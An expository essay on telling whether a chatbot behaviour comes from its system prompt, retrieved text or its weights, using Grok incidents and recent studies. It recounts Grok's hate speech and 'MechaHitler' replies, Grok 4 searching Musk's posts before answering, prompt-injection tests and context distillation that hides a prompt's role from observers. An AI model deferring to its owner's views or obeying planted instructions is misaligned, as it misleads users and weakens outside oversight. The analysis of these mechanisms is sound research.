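The more rules a prompt contains, the less likely a model is to obey all of them. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models for a short essay under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, most of them about words to include or avoid. With 10 rules, between 59% and 94% of replies obeyed every one, depending on the model. With 40 rules, 9% to 31% did, and with 80, almost none did. Even a model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all 10 rules in 60% of its replies, all 40 in 13% and all 80 in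 under 2%. A single line in a long prompt can therefore affect nearly every reply, even if hardly any reply obeys the whole prompt.

Eliav's rules did not conflict with anything the user wanted, and putting them in the system prompt had no consistent advantage. Moving them into the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth. The system label seems to matter mainly when instructions conflict. Conflicts are harder to resolve when there are more levels of priority. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), every model's accuracy fell as the number of levels rose from 6 to 12 and the number of conflicts rose from none to as many as 11.

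An instruction can also have less effect as a conversation gets longer. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a user who asks for every reply to begin with the letter *o*. The model does this once and then stops. One reason is dilution, as the instruction shares the model's attention with more and more tokens. In an invented example, an instruction has 20 tokens, and each gets 20 times the attention weight of an ordinary token. Alongside 1,000 ordinary tokens, the instruction gets 29% of the attention (400 parts in 1,400). Alongside 50,000, it gets less than 1%. A real model runs many attention operations side by side, and some may keep focusing on the instruction, so its influence need not fall this steeply.

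*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured the decline in 11 models over conversations of 50 turns. Adherence fell by an average of 26% with one rule given in the first turn, by 38% with three rules given at the start, and by 63% when rules accumulated during the conversation. When the user replaced the old rule with a new one, adherence returned to its starting level, so the age of the instruction mattered as well as the length of the conversation. These rules came from the user, and a system prompt may hold up better because training gives it priority. However, *IHDec* (2026) reports that models also obeyed system instructions less in multi-turn tests than in single-turn ones, with the largest drop when the user contradicted the instructions twice.

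### What an outsider can look for

A provider can edit and restore a system prompt quickly, so if a behaviour starts and ends abruptly with no new model in between, that favours the prompt over training as the cause. It is much weaker evidence against a filter, a search index or a routing change, which a provider can also switch quickly. The start may look gradual if the change was rolled out in stages, and the end may look gradual if old conversations are included. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) documents a tendency for models to rely too much on their own earlier replies, so a habit that began with an instruction may continue in a thread after the instruction is removed. An observer checking whether the behaviour has stopped should therefore open a new conversation.

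Breadth is another clue, because an unconditional instruction can show up in answers about anything, whereas retrieved text usually changes with the question. But broad habits can also come from the weights, as the goblins did, and many instructions apply only to certain subjects. In February 2025, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, an edit to Grok's prompt briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Questions about unrelated subjects, such as baseball, would not have exposed that edit. If an instruction affects one question in 50, someone who asks 20 random questions has a 67% chance of missing it.

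Models readily reuse words from their context, so replies to unrelated questions may share a phrase from the system prompt or make the same points in the same order. This repetition is stronger evidence of a system prompt when it has nothing to do with the question. But training can also produce stock phrases, especially in refusals, and a document retrieved for every question could cause the same repetition. An instruction about style, such as a request to be concise, may leave no recognisable wording.

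A system prompt belongs to a particular product, so its effects should appear only there. If a bot on a social network misbehaves while the same model answers normally through the developer interface, the weights alone cannot explain the behaviour. But outsiders can seldom confirm that the model is the same. Differences between accounts are even harder to interpret, because a conditional passage in the prompt template, stored memories or a staged rollout could all produce similar differences. And if the provider puts the same line into all its products, comparing them won't isolate its effect.

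A behaviour that weakens in a long conversation, or stops when the user asks for the opposite, is the least dependable sign of a system prompt. Instructions should weaken this way because they compete with everything else in the context, but current models often follow rules about topics and opinions even when the user objects. A provider can also repeat an instruction mid-conversation, as Anthropic does with its reminders. Trained habits can be overridden too, since OpenAI's line in the Codex prompt was useful only if an instruction could suppress a habit that came from the weights.

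### "White genocide" in answers about baseball

Users of X, which Musk also owns, can ask Grok questions by tagging it in a post. It replies publicly, often in fewer than 450 characters, according to PolitiFact. On 14 May 2025, many of its answers began to turn to the claim that white farmers in South Africa are victims of a genocide. When a baseball podcast asked for Gunnar Henderson's statistics, the bot gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). It also raised the subject when asked about the renaming of HBO Max, cuts to Medicaid and a pitcher's salary.

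Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent the bot a photograph from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" Newsday (2025) quotes the reply, which began by calling the claim of white genocide "highly controversial". The reply about the pitcher's salary called it "highly debated". Both replies continued with "Some argue white farmers face" and mentioned the song "Kill the Boer". Golbeck noted that chatbot answers are normally more random and concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response or variations on it.

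These replies differed in wording but agreed in substance, and some answered the user's question first, as one would expect if a model composed each reply with the same extra text in its context. Ordinary software inserting a fixed message would have used the same wording every time.

CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reports that its journalists reproduced the behaviour from several accounts, which makes one user's stored memories an unlikely cause. The day before, Musk had shared a video of white crosses along a South African road, with a caption claiming that each stood for a murdered white farmer. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reports that when users asked Grok about the video, it replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. That reply provides a baseline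 for comparison. By Thursday morning the behaviour had stopped. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) quotes a reply about the politician Robert F. Kennedy Jr. that included the phrase "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real", though a chatbot's account of its own instructions is unreliable.

The speed of the change was stronger evidence of an edited system prompt than the range of answers affected. A chatbot can keep raising the same subject in unrelated answers without being instructed to. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answers about almost anything, because Anthropic had found the model's internal representation of the bridge and amplified it. But work of that kind takes preparation. Two computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media suspected the system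 prompt because editing it is the quickest way to change a bot's output if side effects don't matter.

Late on Thursday xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, directing the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder reports that the company restored the previous version and said it would start publishing its prompts. xAI did not name the person or disclose the altered text. Without the company's statement, outsiders could not have ruled out a retrieval fault that put the same posts about South Africa into every context. The subject was widely discussed on X that week, after the United States had admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees.

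Golbeck guessed that whoever made the change had bungled it, so that the response came up far more often than intended. If so, people noticed so soon because of the mistake. An instruction limited to questions about South Africa would not have affected the answers about baseball. The main evidence would then have been a change of opinion on one subject, and to notice it an observer would have needed something like the earlier answer about the crosses for comparison.

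*Grok's Fixation on South Africa* mentions that Grok, in answer to a later question, expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change, but an instruction about South Africa would not obviously have that effect. The altered text may have been broader than the public description of it, or xAI may have blamed the change for an unrelated failure.

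### Old instructions and hostile posts

Grok's next failure came from the software that assembles the prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to code upstream of the X bot restored a set of discarded instructions that affected how the bot interpreted users' posts. Over the next day it produced antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the bot offline.

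To find the cause, the company ran ablations on the wording of the instructions. It identified three passages as responsible:

- The bot was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging, without repeating information from the original post.

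According to xAI, these lines led the bot to set aside its usual values to be engaging, and to reinforce leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The instruction to reflect a post's tone made it prioritise consistency with earlier posts over refusing an unsavoury request.

In May, the altered prompt had introduced the subject itself, so the bot could bring it up in response to almost any question. The July instruction about tone had no political content, but it made the answer depend more on the posts in front of the bot, which is where the political content came from. A bot that mirrors the user's tone will just be friendly when it gets a friendly question about a dog. In terms of the expression from the first section, the July prompt changed how the answer varied with another part of the context.

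Invented figures show what this means for a test. Suppose these are the shares of replies that contain hate speech:

| | Ordinary thread | Thread with extremist posts |
|---|---|---|
| Usual instructions | 0.1% | 1% |
| Old instructions restored | 0.2% | 20% |

Removing the old instructions lowers the rate in extremist threads from 20% to 1%, and keeping them but removing the extremist posts lowers it to 0.2%. The instructions and the posts were both responsible in the sense used here, even though only xAI could fix the instructions. Someone who repeated Golbeck's test with photographs of dogs would have found almost nothing wrong.

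Tests of a later Grok model give some evidence that a system prompt can control how much the rest of the context sways the answer. McCauley and colleagues hid instructions in emails, web pages and other material that a tool returned to the model. Grok 4.20 resisted these instructions 31.0% of the time with no warning in the system prompt and 88.9% of the time with a detailed one. The experiment tested commands rather than tone, but the weights and the hidden commands were the same in both conditions. The July instruction did the opposite of such a warning by telling the bot to take its cue from what it read.

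The weights also contributed, since a prompt can only bring out what the model can produce. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that toxic output was no surprise from a model initially trained on unfiltered online text. xAI's ablations held the model fixed, so they could show which lines made the difference for Grok, but not whether another model would have reacted the same way. The company also gave no rates, so it is unclear how much each line mattered or whether any would have been harmless without the others.

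Engadget notes that the bot made Nazi references unprompted in some cases. This fits xAI's explanation less well, because a bot that only mirrored its users should not have done so. An earlier post in the thread might account for some of these references, and the line about giving offence could have led to others without any cue from a user.

Outsiders would have struggled to reach xAI's diagnosis. Musk had promoted an update to Grok only days earlier, so a change in the model could plausibly have been the cause. The fix did not isolate the cause either, because xAI removed one directive on the Tuesday, took the bot offline, deleted the old code and then reworked the whole system. The published prompts would not have helped. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending the politically correct appeared nowhere in their history.

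## How retrieved text changes answers, and the traces it leaves

The extremist posts that shaped Grok's replies in July 2025 were in its context because users had tagged it in the threads where they appeared. Retrieval can also add text that nobody in the conversation supplied, so an answer may depend on a page that neither the provider nor the user has read.

### From a question to a handful of passages

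The simplest kind of retrieval searches a fixed document store, such as a company's manuals or a copy of Wikipedia. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe a typical pipeline. They cut Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens and began each with the page's title. For every question, a keyword search picked 30 passages, a slower and more accurate model ranked them, and the top five went into the chatbot's context.

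The keyword search used a formula known as BM25. It gives a passage a higher score for containing more of the query's words, counts rare words more heavily and corrects for length. The main alternative uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the query's vector *q* and the passage's vector *d*:

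**similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)**

Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the query is (0.6, 0.8), a passage at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and a passage at (1, 0) scores 0.60. If the system keeps the top five passages, the fifth enters the context whole and the sixth is left out, even if their scores differ by only 0.001. A slight rewording of the query can therefore change which one is included.

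Software then pastes the chosen passages into a template. The template in *VeriCite* (2025) contains an instruction, the question, the numbered passages with their titles, and the word "Answer:", after which the model starts generating. The instruction requires the model to cite at least one passage in every sentence, even if the sentence doesn't draw on any of the passages.

### When the model does the searching

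In many chat products, the model runs the search. It decides whether to search, writes a query, reads the results, and then searches again, opens a page or answers. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave in the spring of 2025. The log showed no page visits for 15.6% of all the answers and 34% of those from Google's Gemini models. A model may therefore answer from its weights alone even when search is switched on.

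On hard questions, agents now search many times but open few pages. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports medians of 14 to 33 searches per question, depending on the agent. In *GISA* (2026), models averaged 7.57 queries and 4.63 pages per task, while people averaged 3.53 queries and 19.03 pages. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) also found more queries than page visits and concluded that models take what they can from the short excerpts in the search results. So an answer may be based on two lines chosen by a search engine, and a user who opens the cited page may see much more than the model did.

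A model's weights influence what it finds because they influence its search queries. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that, for every model tested, the key information in more than half of the queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in an earlier search result. Models also differ in what they do when the results don't confirm a first guess. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) illustrates this with a search for a particular ramen shop near Tokyo station. GPT-5.5 tends to drop its guess and go back to the clues, while Claude Opus 4.7 tends to keep searching for the same shop.

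A search engine can also tilt an answer by changing only the order of its results. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave agents the same medical studies twice, once with the supporting studies ranked first and once with the opposing ones first. They scored each study from −1 (against) to 1 (for), and the average score of the studies an agent read differed by 0.24 between the two orders.

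### When a passage contradicts the weights

Retrieved text usually overrides what the model learned in training, at least when nothing else in the context supports the learned answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed one false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director, before each of 450 questions. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer. In the middle column, the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In the last column, which covers 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

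| | False sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

Without the false sentence, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so there was often no correct learned answer to override. But even for the best-known third of the subjects, Claude adopted the false answer 98.7% of the time. Once it had committed to an answer, Claude switched less often on well-known subjects (71.7%) than on obscure ones (95.3%).

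Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, looked only at questions that a model could answer correctly by itself. When they supplied a wrong set of facts, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gave the right answer only 8.2% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 12.0%, although the prompt allowed both to use what they had learned.

A retrieved passage has less influence on the answer when it is less plausible. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed dates in retrieved passages and asked the same questions again. Among the cases they could classify, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original date in 4.6% when the date was moved by two to five years, and in 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. The larger Qwen2.5-14B often gave both dates and flagged the source as apparently wrong.

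The wording of the question can matter as much as the passage. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Replacing a plain question with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the answer it had learned in training by 95 percentage points. Fine-tuning after pretraining raised the rate of learned answers about capitals by 41.4 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 but lowered it by 10 points in Qwen3. If a chatbot starts repeating errors from web pages, the cause may therefore be a change in its weights rather than its search index.

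A correct answer doesn't show how the model used the retrieved text either. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a retrieved page that repeats the myth that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. A model that says it doesn't may have noticed the conflict or ignored the page. When they inserted misconceptions like this one, a standard retrieval system answered correctly only 15.0% of the time.

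### The traces this leaves

Information from after a model's training cutoff is the clearest sign that an answer drew on something outside the weights. *LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before its construction, and no model answered 2% of them without search. Recent information in an answer doesn't prove that the model searched, because it could also come from stored memory or the system prompt. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5, for example, contains recent facts. An observer also needs to know the cutoff of the model that is answering, which may have changed without notice.

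Copied errors can help identify the page an answer drew on. In May 2024, Google's search engine displayed advice to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Pham and Tran trace the glue advice to a joke in a forum thread and the rock advice to a satirical article. The odder the error, the less likely it is to appear in both the answer and the page by coincidence. But an old page may also have been in the training data, in which case the model could repeat its error without searching, so an error that first appeared online last week is better evidence of retrieval.

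If someone corrects the page and the answer changes soon afterwards, with no new model or prompt, that is even stronger evidence that the answer came from the page. Changing the whole search system can also have large effects on the same model's answers. In *LiveNewsBench*, GPT-5.2 was 16% more accurate with OpenAI's own search service than with the researchers' search agent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 42% less accurate with Anthropic's. The index may not account for all of these differences, since the services may also differ in their instructions and in how many searches they allow.

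Retrieval can also make an answer depend on how the question is worded, because two phrasings with the same meaning can produce different queries and bring in different passages. But wording can change an answer even when the passage stays the same, as the experiment with capitals showed. The observer should therefore check whether the sources changed along with the answer.

The most obvious test is to switch search off. If a claim disappears, it probably depended on retrieval, though switching search off may also remove lines from the system prompt, as it does in Grok's template. A claim that survives is harder to interpret, because the model's weights may contain the same fact as the retrieved page. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of web search, within four attempts.

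Having no search is also different from having a search that finds nothing useful. *LiveBrowseComp* left the search tool in place but removed every document that supported the right answer, and MiniMax's score fell to 8.0%. The irrelevant results had led it away from answers it could have given without searching. An outsider who compares answers with search on and search off therefore measures the combined effect of good passages, bad passages and the act of searching.

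Visible search steps and citations are easier to collect than any of these, but they can be incomplete. Strauss and colleagues found that Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten relevant pages and cited five, while Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers. GPT-4o's citations matched its log almost perfectly. The researchers suspect that OpenAI trimmed the log to the cited pages, because 7% of the citations pointed to pages missing from the log.

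### Removing one passage at a time

Someone who controls the context can measure how much a passage contributed by deleting it. Suppose a model gives an answer *y* a probability of 0.60 when five passages are in its context, and 0.05 when one of them, *s*, is missing. The usual score is the difference in log probability:

**score(s) = log p(y | all passages) − log p(y | all passages except s) = log(0.60 / 0.05) ≈ 2.5**

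The answer was 12 times as likely with the passage as without it. A score near zero means that deleting the passage made little difference, and a negative score means that the passage made the answer less likely. An outsider can run this comparison through a developer interface by supplying the passages directly. If the interface doesn't return log probabilities, sampling will still show an effect this large, since the answer should appear in about 12 of 20 replies with the passage and about 1 of 20 without it. In a chat product with live search, the user can't delete a page from the results.

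This method can find causes that a citation would miss. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that misreads a passage and makes a false statement. No passage supports the statement, so there is nothing to cite, but deleting the misread passage would make the statement less likely.

If two passages contain the same fact, deleting either one might lower the answer's probability only from 0.60 to 0.58, a score of 0.03, so neither would seem to matter. The same problem arises when a trained refusal and a filter both block the same question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid this by deleting random subsets. Each run drops about half of the sentences in the context, so two duplicates are both missing in roughly a quarter of the runs. They fit a simple formula that predicts the answer's log-odds from which sentences are present, and each sentence's weight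 in the formula is its score. In one example they needed only 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences. Deleting sentences one at a time would have taken 99 runs, one for each sentence and one for the full context, which is how *AttriBoT* (2024) counts them.

A low score might suggest that the answer came from the weights. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) makes this a rule, treating a passage with less than an equal share of the total positive score as a sign that the model relied mainly on its training. Abbas and colleagues found that deletion is poor at telling the two sources apart. On their measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, deleting single passages scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on six models. ContextCite, which they ran on one of these models, scored 0.51. After a passage is deleted, the model can still reach the same answer from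 another passage or from its weights.

Changing a fact in the retrieved passages helps show whether an answer came from them or from the model's weights. Abbas and colleagues changed a value, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages. If the model gave the new value, it was following the passages, and if it gave the old one, they classed the answer as coming from the weights. At first they edited only the text of the passages, so a model could still read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics", which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory. Even a thorough replacement can mislead, because a model might have used the original passage but rejected the edited one as implausible. If that sometimes happens, one would expect the higher rates found for replacement dates far from the original.

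### How often a citation names the real source

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the passage supports the statement and also helped to cause it. If a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, then attaches a page that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. A reader can't tell it from a faithful one. A model instructed to cite a source in every sentence has to attach one even when no passage influenced what it wrote.

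In the replacement test, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that Abbas and colleagues could classify came from the weights, depending on the model. The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the answers that came from the weights, about as often as for answers that followed the passages. When an answer did follow the passages, the cited passage contained the right value 86% to 99.5% of the time. Most citations therefore named a passage that could have supplied the answer, but those that didn't looked no different. A standard automatic check, which tests whether the cited passage supports the sentence, did no better than chance at finding them. The models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and in the one family that had several sizes, the share of answers from the weights rose with size.

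Another test is to copy a few words from a model's answer into a different document and see whether the model then cites that document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the context.

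This happened for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better overall, which is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on citations. When Wallat and colleagues introduced this test in 2024, they reported rates of up to 57% for an older model. Khan and Bhuyan added a control without the planted words, which showed that raw rates can be misleading. In one version of the test, models cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time, but they had cited the same passage every time before it was altered.

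The planted words show that a citation can follow surface wording, but they don't show that the answer came from the weights. In the Joker example, the model may well have read the article about Ledger and then cited the wrong passage. A citation helps an outside observer choose a passage to test, but the observer still needs to delete or edit that passage to show that it affected the answer.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

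xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after the earlier version's antisemitic replies. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, soon noticed something odd when he asked, "Who do you support in the Israel vs. Palestine conflict?" and demanded a one-word answer. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering 'Sensitive' Questions*, the screen showed the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views", and Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages before it answered "Israel".

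Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt. The visible steps included a web search for Musk's stance on the conflict and a search of X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok again answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches for questions about abortion, the First Amendment and US immigration. Grok did not look up Musk when someone asked for the best type of mango.

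Willison looked for an instruction in the system prompt, the most obvious explanation, and found none. Grok readily repeated its prompt, which included an instruction to answer controversial questions by searching for sources that represent all sides. Neither the prompt nor the search tool's instructions, which Willison also asked for, mentioned Musk. A prompt obtained this way could be incomplete, but nothing in this one suggested that xAI was trying to keep it secret.

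The best clue came when Willison changed two words of the question, to "Who should one support". Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X, then gave a long reply with a table of arguments for each side, despite the request for a single word. The search index was the same and, as far as anyone could tell, so were the weights and system prompt. The new wording had changed what Grok searched for, and therefore what it found.

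Willison guessed that the model connected "you" with Grok, Grok with xAI, and xAI with its owner, Musk. The system prompt supplied part of this connection by telling the model that it was Grok 4, built by xAI. On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. In a comment added to the prompt by 13 July, xAI had called this behaviour undesirable and promised "a fix to the underlying model". The company evidently thought that the tendency was in the weights, but it did not explain which part of training had produced it.

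The evidence that Grok chose to search for Musk's views is stronger than the evidence that those views decided its answer. Nobody reported replacing Musk's posts with posts that took the other side, or asking the question many times with search off. One user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's views and answer "Palestine". This is consistent with the answer depending on the search, but two single replies could also differ by chance.

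A second fault showed the role of retrieval more clearly. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" in its replies of 8 July. The association was only days old and had spread just as Grok 4 came out, so it had almost no time to enter the weights. The new model was treating web content about Grok's earlier replies as information about itself.

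xAI dealt with both faults by editing the prompts. One new line said that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another, which Willison (2025) found in a separate file, told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity or preferences, and to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked". These edits could stop the searches without removing Musk's posts or the meme from X, and without changing the tendency that had led Grok to look for them.

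## How one mechanism can hide, imitate or amplify another

After xAI edited Grok 4's prompts, new users would have seen no sign of the model's habit of looking up Elon Musk's opinions. A developer can also hide the role of a prompt by training its effects into the weights and then deleting the prompt.

### Training a prompt into the weights

A long system prompt takes up context space and adds computation to every request. To avoid this, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a prompt as it would have answered with one. The paper's prompt consisted of fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant.

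Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt has a different effect. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the same list doesn't open with 64, though it soon picks up the pattern if someone else starts counting. The training therefore has to copy what the prompt makes the model do. Let *C* be the prompt, *x* a user's message, *θ₀* the original weights and *θ* the weights in training. For a chatbot, the objective is:

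**minimise the average over x of KL( p(y | C, x; θ₀) ‖ p(y | x; θ) )**

The divergence is zero when the new model without the prompt gives every answer the same probability as the old model with it.

Early distilled models came close to matching the prompted models they imitated, but fell short. In the 2021 work, human raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method to task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. On ten language tasks, its model scored 43.4 with the instructions in its context. Without them, it scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 after.

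A newer version trains the model on answers it writes itself. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had the model answer without the prompt, then compared its probabilities at each token with those of a teacher that could see the prompt. They also swapped the two distributions in the divergence, which pushes the model towards the teacher's most likely answers. On medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.4% with no prompt, 72.2% with one and 76.7% after distillation. The distilled model outscored the prompted one, so it was not an exact copy of it either.

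### When replies cannot settle the cause

Suppose deployment A runs the original weights with the prompt, and deployment B runs the distilled weights without it. An observer sends messages *x₁, x₂, …*, receives replies *y₁, y₂, …* and updates the odds between the two explanations:

**odds of A against B afterwards = odds before × [p_A(y₁ | x₁) / p_B(y₁ | x₁)] × [p_A(y₂ | x₂) / p_B(y₂ | x₂)] × …**

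If the two deployments match exactly on every message the observer tries, each fraction equals one, and the odds do not change however many replies the observer collects.

When the match is only approximate, the KL divergence gives the average evidence per reply, measured as the logarithm of the fraction. Context distillation reduces this divergence, so each reply gives an observer less evidence. If A is running and the divergence is 0.01 per reply, moving the odds by a factor of 20 takes about 300 replies, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. This estimate assumes the observer knows both distributions, and an outsider seldom knows either.

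For a single token, an exact match is possible in theory. Inside the model, a layer multiplies a matrix of weights *W* by a vector *z*, and the context affects the result by changing *z* into another vector, *z_C*. Adding the following matrix to *W* has the same effect without the context:

**ΔW = W (z_C − z) zᵀ / |z|²**

Because zᵀz equals |z|², multiplying ΔW by *z* gives W(z_C − z), so (W + ΔW)z = W z_C. *Learning without training* (2025) proved a similar result for a simple type of layer. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended it to the layers of current models, where a second adjustment carries the rest of the context's effect. They tested it on Google's Gemma 3 with a request for a slightly annoyed robot's forecast of the weather on Mars. Without the request, the altered weights gave almost the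 same token probabilities as the original weights did with it.

The adjustment depends on *z*, so it had to be recalculated for every token. A deployed chatbot uses one fixed set of weights for all its conversations, and the theorem does not guarantee that any fixed set can reproduce a prompt's effect for every input. An observer may therefore still find messages to which a distilled model and a prompted one respond differently.

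### What can break the tie

Putting the original prompt back is one way to find such a difference. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts into several models and then tested the models with and without those prompts. The table gives the percentage of medical questions that each of four of these models answered correctly.

| | Original, no prompt | Original, with prompt | Distilled, no prompt | Distilled, prompt restored |
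|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 70.4 |

The two middle columns are close, so scores alone would hardly distinguish a prompted model from a distilled one. But the same prompt that raised the original Llama-3.2-3B's score by 13 points lowered the distilled version's score by 9.5. Ordinary distillation controls only how the model answers without the prompt, so its behaviour with the prompt can drift. Restoring the prompt reduced accuracy in 8 of the 14 combinations of model and task.

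A drop therefore suggests that training has absorbed the prompt. A gain is ambiguous, because distillation may have absorbed only part of the prompt, as with Qwen2.5-7B. A developer can also remove this trace through training. When Wang and colleagues added a penalty for answering differently with and without the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B scored 74.7% without the prompt and 75.3% with it. To try the test on a chat product, an outsider would need the text of the suspected prompt and would need to know how an ordinary prompted model reacts to a second copy of its instructions.

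Watching the product over time can also distinguish a prompted habit from a distilled one. A provider can delete a line from a prompt overnight, but needs different weights to remove a distilled habit. Evidence from outside the replies, such as a leaked prompt or a note announcing a new model, may quickly settle the question even when collecting more replies could not.

The same applies to facts. If a model learned in training that Canberra is Australia's capital and also retrieves a page containing that fact, its answer "Canberra" could have come from either source. The tests from the section on retrieval, such as editing the page, would help show which, as would the provider's search log.

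### Prompted and trained versions of the same behaviour

A system prompt and fine-tuning can produce similar behaviour. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F. They supplied each fact either in a highly persuasive system prompt or by fine-tuning the model on 40,000 invented documents consistent with it. Both versions of the model used most of the false facts in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

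The prompted version often gave up the false fact when the researchers told it to examine its beliefs or had another model argue against it for four turns. Under the same challenges, the fine-tuned version mostly kept the fact, unless it contradicted basic knowledge, as a false law of gravity would. An observer might therefore press a chatbot on a doubtful claim and, if it backs down, suspect that the claim came from its context.

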